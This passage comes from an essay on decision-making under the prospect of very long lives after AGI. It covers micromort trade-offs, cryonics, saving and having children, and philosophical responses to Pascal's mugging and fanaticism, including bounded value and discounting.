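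From middle age on, this ranking holds only if preservation works well. If better habits cut a man's death rate by a fifth, his chance of surviving a ten-year wait for treatments would rise from 97.3% to 97.8% if he starts the wait at 40, and from 70% to 75% if he starts at 70. His risk of death would fall by about 5,000 micromorts in the first case and 50,000 in the second. Giving up 10,000 miles of driving a year for the same ten years would reduce it by about 1,000.

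One commenter on the post had taken the argument seriously several years earlier. He concluded that he should protect his brain above all, since medicine would probably find other organs easier to repair. He therefore ate fewer refined carbohydrates and exercised more. He later cared less about his own survival, partly because he felt more compassion for others and took more seriously the idea that the self is an illusion.

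According to guesses in the 2023 post, living healthily and avoiding danger adds about one percentage point (10,000 micromorts) to a person's chance of surviving until AGI, and one person's work on AI safety could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least a few in a million. That work lowers the person's own risk of death by only a few micromorts, so a purely selfish person would benefit far more from exercise. But the same work protects eight billion people, so each one-in-a-million reduction in risk saves 8,000 lives on average.

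*Cryonics* means storing a person's brain or body at a very low temperature after death in the hope that someone can later revive them. Zerner puts the chance that it works at about 30%, mostly because supporters are optimistic and people he respects have signed up. He considers it well worth paying for, but not reliable enough to let him stop worrying about death. Gustafsson and Kosonen note doubts about whether memories would survive the process. A person who lost their memories would not survive if survival requires psychological continuity, but might if it requires only the same brain.

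Cryonics can be worthwhile even at much lower odds. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of dying before AGI, AGI goes well half the time, and revival works in one case in 20. Signing up adds 0.25 percentage points to their chance of a long life. If that life lasts 1,400 years, they gain 3.5 years on average, or about a month with a 3% discount rate.

### Saving and having children

Most planning for a very long life can wait. People who are young now will probably learn within an ordinary lifetime whether medicine can stop ageing, and someone who then expects another thousand years can start planning for them at 80. The main exception is avoiding death and lasting brain damage, since either could prevent the person from having that life.

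Savings matter most if the treatments never arrive, because old people will then need ordinary pensions. In 22% of futures in the 2023 post's main model, the author dies before ageing ends, from something other than AGI. In the other 78%, AGI either kills the author or brings medicine so advanced that great wealth may well come with it, and a pension might make little difference. So people who expect AGI soon have some reason to save less, but not to stop saving. They also have a reason to save more, because people who own wealth when AGI arrives might keep their share for thousands of years, as the section on lock-in described.

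If treatments do arrive, people will have plenty of time to save. At 3% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $19,000 in a century and $2.6 billion in 500 years, although everyone could earn such returns only if the whole economy grew as fast. Because money can also help someone live long enough to benefit, *An analogy between longtermism and lifespan extension* suggests that spending on longevity instead of present comfort may be worthwhile. A response to the post points out that this leaves less for charity.

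Putting off having children is riskier than putting off saving. Some people who expect superintelligence soon would rather see how it turns out before having children. If medicine restores fertility along with youth, they will lose little by waiting, but if it doesn't, they may miss their only chance. Others hesitate because a child born now might die young in an AI catastrophe. That worry depends on the risk from AI, and the assumed lifespan matters mainly because it changes how much the child could gain. In the 2023 model, the people born latest are the most likely to die from AGI, but also the most likely to have the option of a very long life.

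### When a huge payoff decides everything

If each mile of driving takes away a year of life, nobody should ever drive to see a friend. Many philosophers take conclusions like this as a sign that something is wrong with the calculation. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and use magic to give him a vast number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But he values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, and so on without limit, so the mugger can persuade him by promising more days. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, he should accept any promise worth more than a quadrillion wallets.

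*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the Pascal's mugging story without magic, using plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard it is to avoid such conclusions. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the promised life by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each looks like a good deal. But after 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

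Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have one of three faults. A *reckless* theory gives up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. A *timid* theory refuses some tiny increase in risk, however large the possible gain. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Francis's short guide to the paper, *Summary*, gives everyday examples. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow from a loan shark for a party celebrating a lottery win you hope to have tomorrow.

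The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that anyone who rejects it must either give up the same principle about A, B and C or hold that, at some point, no increase in the payoff can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. People who reject it may also find that their choices depend on their beliefs about distant events they can't affect, such as how well people lived in an ancient civilisation. Wilkinson finds these consequences harder to accept than the reckless option. Gustafsson and Kosonen also lean towards following expected utility, because people who depart from it are vulnerable to a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave them worse off.

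Wilkinson writes about morality, where the total value can keep growing because more people can exist. It is less obvious that the value of one person's life keeps growing in proportion to its length.

### Ways out and their costs

The table shows what the main responses imply for a 10% chance of living a billion years. The limit of 1,000 years and the threshold of one in a million are only examples.

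| Rule | Cost of one micromort | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Count every year equally | 100 years | A small chance of an enormous life outweighs everything else |
| Limit the value of any life to that of 1,000 present years | Up to 53 minutes | People who already expect a very long life should take almost no risk to extend it |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | Under 2 minutes | A person's own distant happiness and suffering hardly count |
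| Ignore changes in probability below one in a million | Nothing | Many small risks can add up to a large one |

If the value of a life has a limit, each extra year adds less as the total approaches that limit. Suppose x years of life are worth 1,000 × (1 − e^(−x/1000)) present years. Someone certain of living 10,000 years then already has more than 99.99% of the maximum value. By this formula, they should refuse a one-in-20,000 risk of death even if taking it would otherwise extend their life to a billion years, which is a clear case of timidity.

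Discounting the future prevents large totals only when they come from a long life. A mugger could instead promise a single day tomorrow that was a quadrillion times better than any other, and discounting would barely reduce its value.

A person who ignores tiny probabilities can refuse the mugger, but a 10% chance of a billion years isn't tiny. The chance that driving one particular mile loses them those years is tiny, about one in a billion. If they ignore it, every mile seems to carry no risk. But driving 10,000 miles a year for 50 years carries a 0.5% risk of death, which lowers their chance of a billion years by about 0.05 percentage points, well above the threshold. The answer therefore depends on whether they judge each trip separately or their driving as a whole. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends ignoring tiny probabilities and proposes applying the rule twice in cases like the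 devil's exchanges, where each step changes the probability by less than the threshold. That helps only if the person also considers the result of the whole series.

Another response is to distrust the numbers. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. This seems sensible for someone whose estimate comes to 100 million years, since they are much more likely to have made a wrong assumption than to understand the distant future so precisely. But it solves the problem only if their confidence falls at least as fast as the promised lifespan grows. People also reply to the mugger that keeping the wallet might bring an equally huge reward, so the possibilities cancel out. That reply doesn't work well for lifespans because, religion aside, there is no comparable reason to think dying early would lead to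 a longer life.

Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss an argument for thinking that very long lives are much less likely. Someone who lives for a billion years spends only a ten-millionth of that time in their first century, so being that young seems to be evidence of a short life. They do not think the usual replies fully succeed. But everyone alive in 2026 is young by this standard, however long they go on to live, so a person's present age seems to provide little evidence about how long they will live.

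The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recommends setting the calculation aside. His blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can sometimes ignore it without being irrational. That is plausible for a lifespan of a billion years, but it leaves open whether the theory still works for 1,400 or 10,000 years.

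A 10% chance is not especially small, so the main problem in this case is the size of the payoff. The possibility of living a billion years outweighs every other consideration only if a billion years is 100,000 times as good as 10,000 years. A person can value a long life highly without believing that. If concern for one's future self halves every century, a 43% chance of 1,400 years counts for about 56 present years, compared with 31 for an ordinary life. The total then justifies two to three times the usual caution, which is a good reason to drive sober and see a doctor regularly, but not to give up cars.

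### If the long life might be terrible

As in the section on lock-in, a small chance of very long suffering can make an undiscounted total negative. Suppose someone who survives until AGI has a 10% chance of a billion good years and a 1% chance of a billion bad ones. If each bad year is more than ten times as bad as a good year is good, surviving counts as a loss. *Possible divergence in AGI risk tolerance* observes that a selfish person might find such a risk unacceptable, unless they expected to recognise the danger and be able to escape it by dying. One of Zerner's commenters considered it fairly unlikely that a failed AI would prevent that escape, because its designers would have to aim at that outcome as precisely as at a good one. A cruel human ruler with a loyal AI could prevent it more easily.

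Nobody can estimate the chance of such a future well enough to tell whether it is slightly above or below 1%, so a small change in a guess could move a person who follows the undiscounted sum from extreme caution to none. With a 3% discount rate, the good and bad possibilities in this example each count for about 3.3 present years and roughly cancel. That leaves the 18 years that an ordinary life is worth at that rate, which are reason enough to wear a seat belt.
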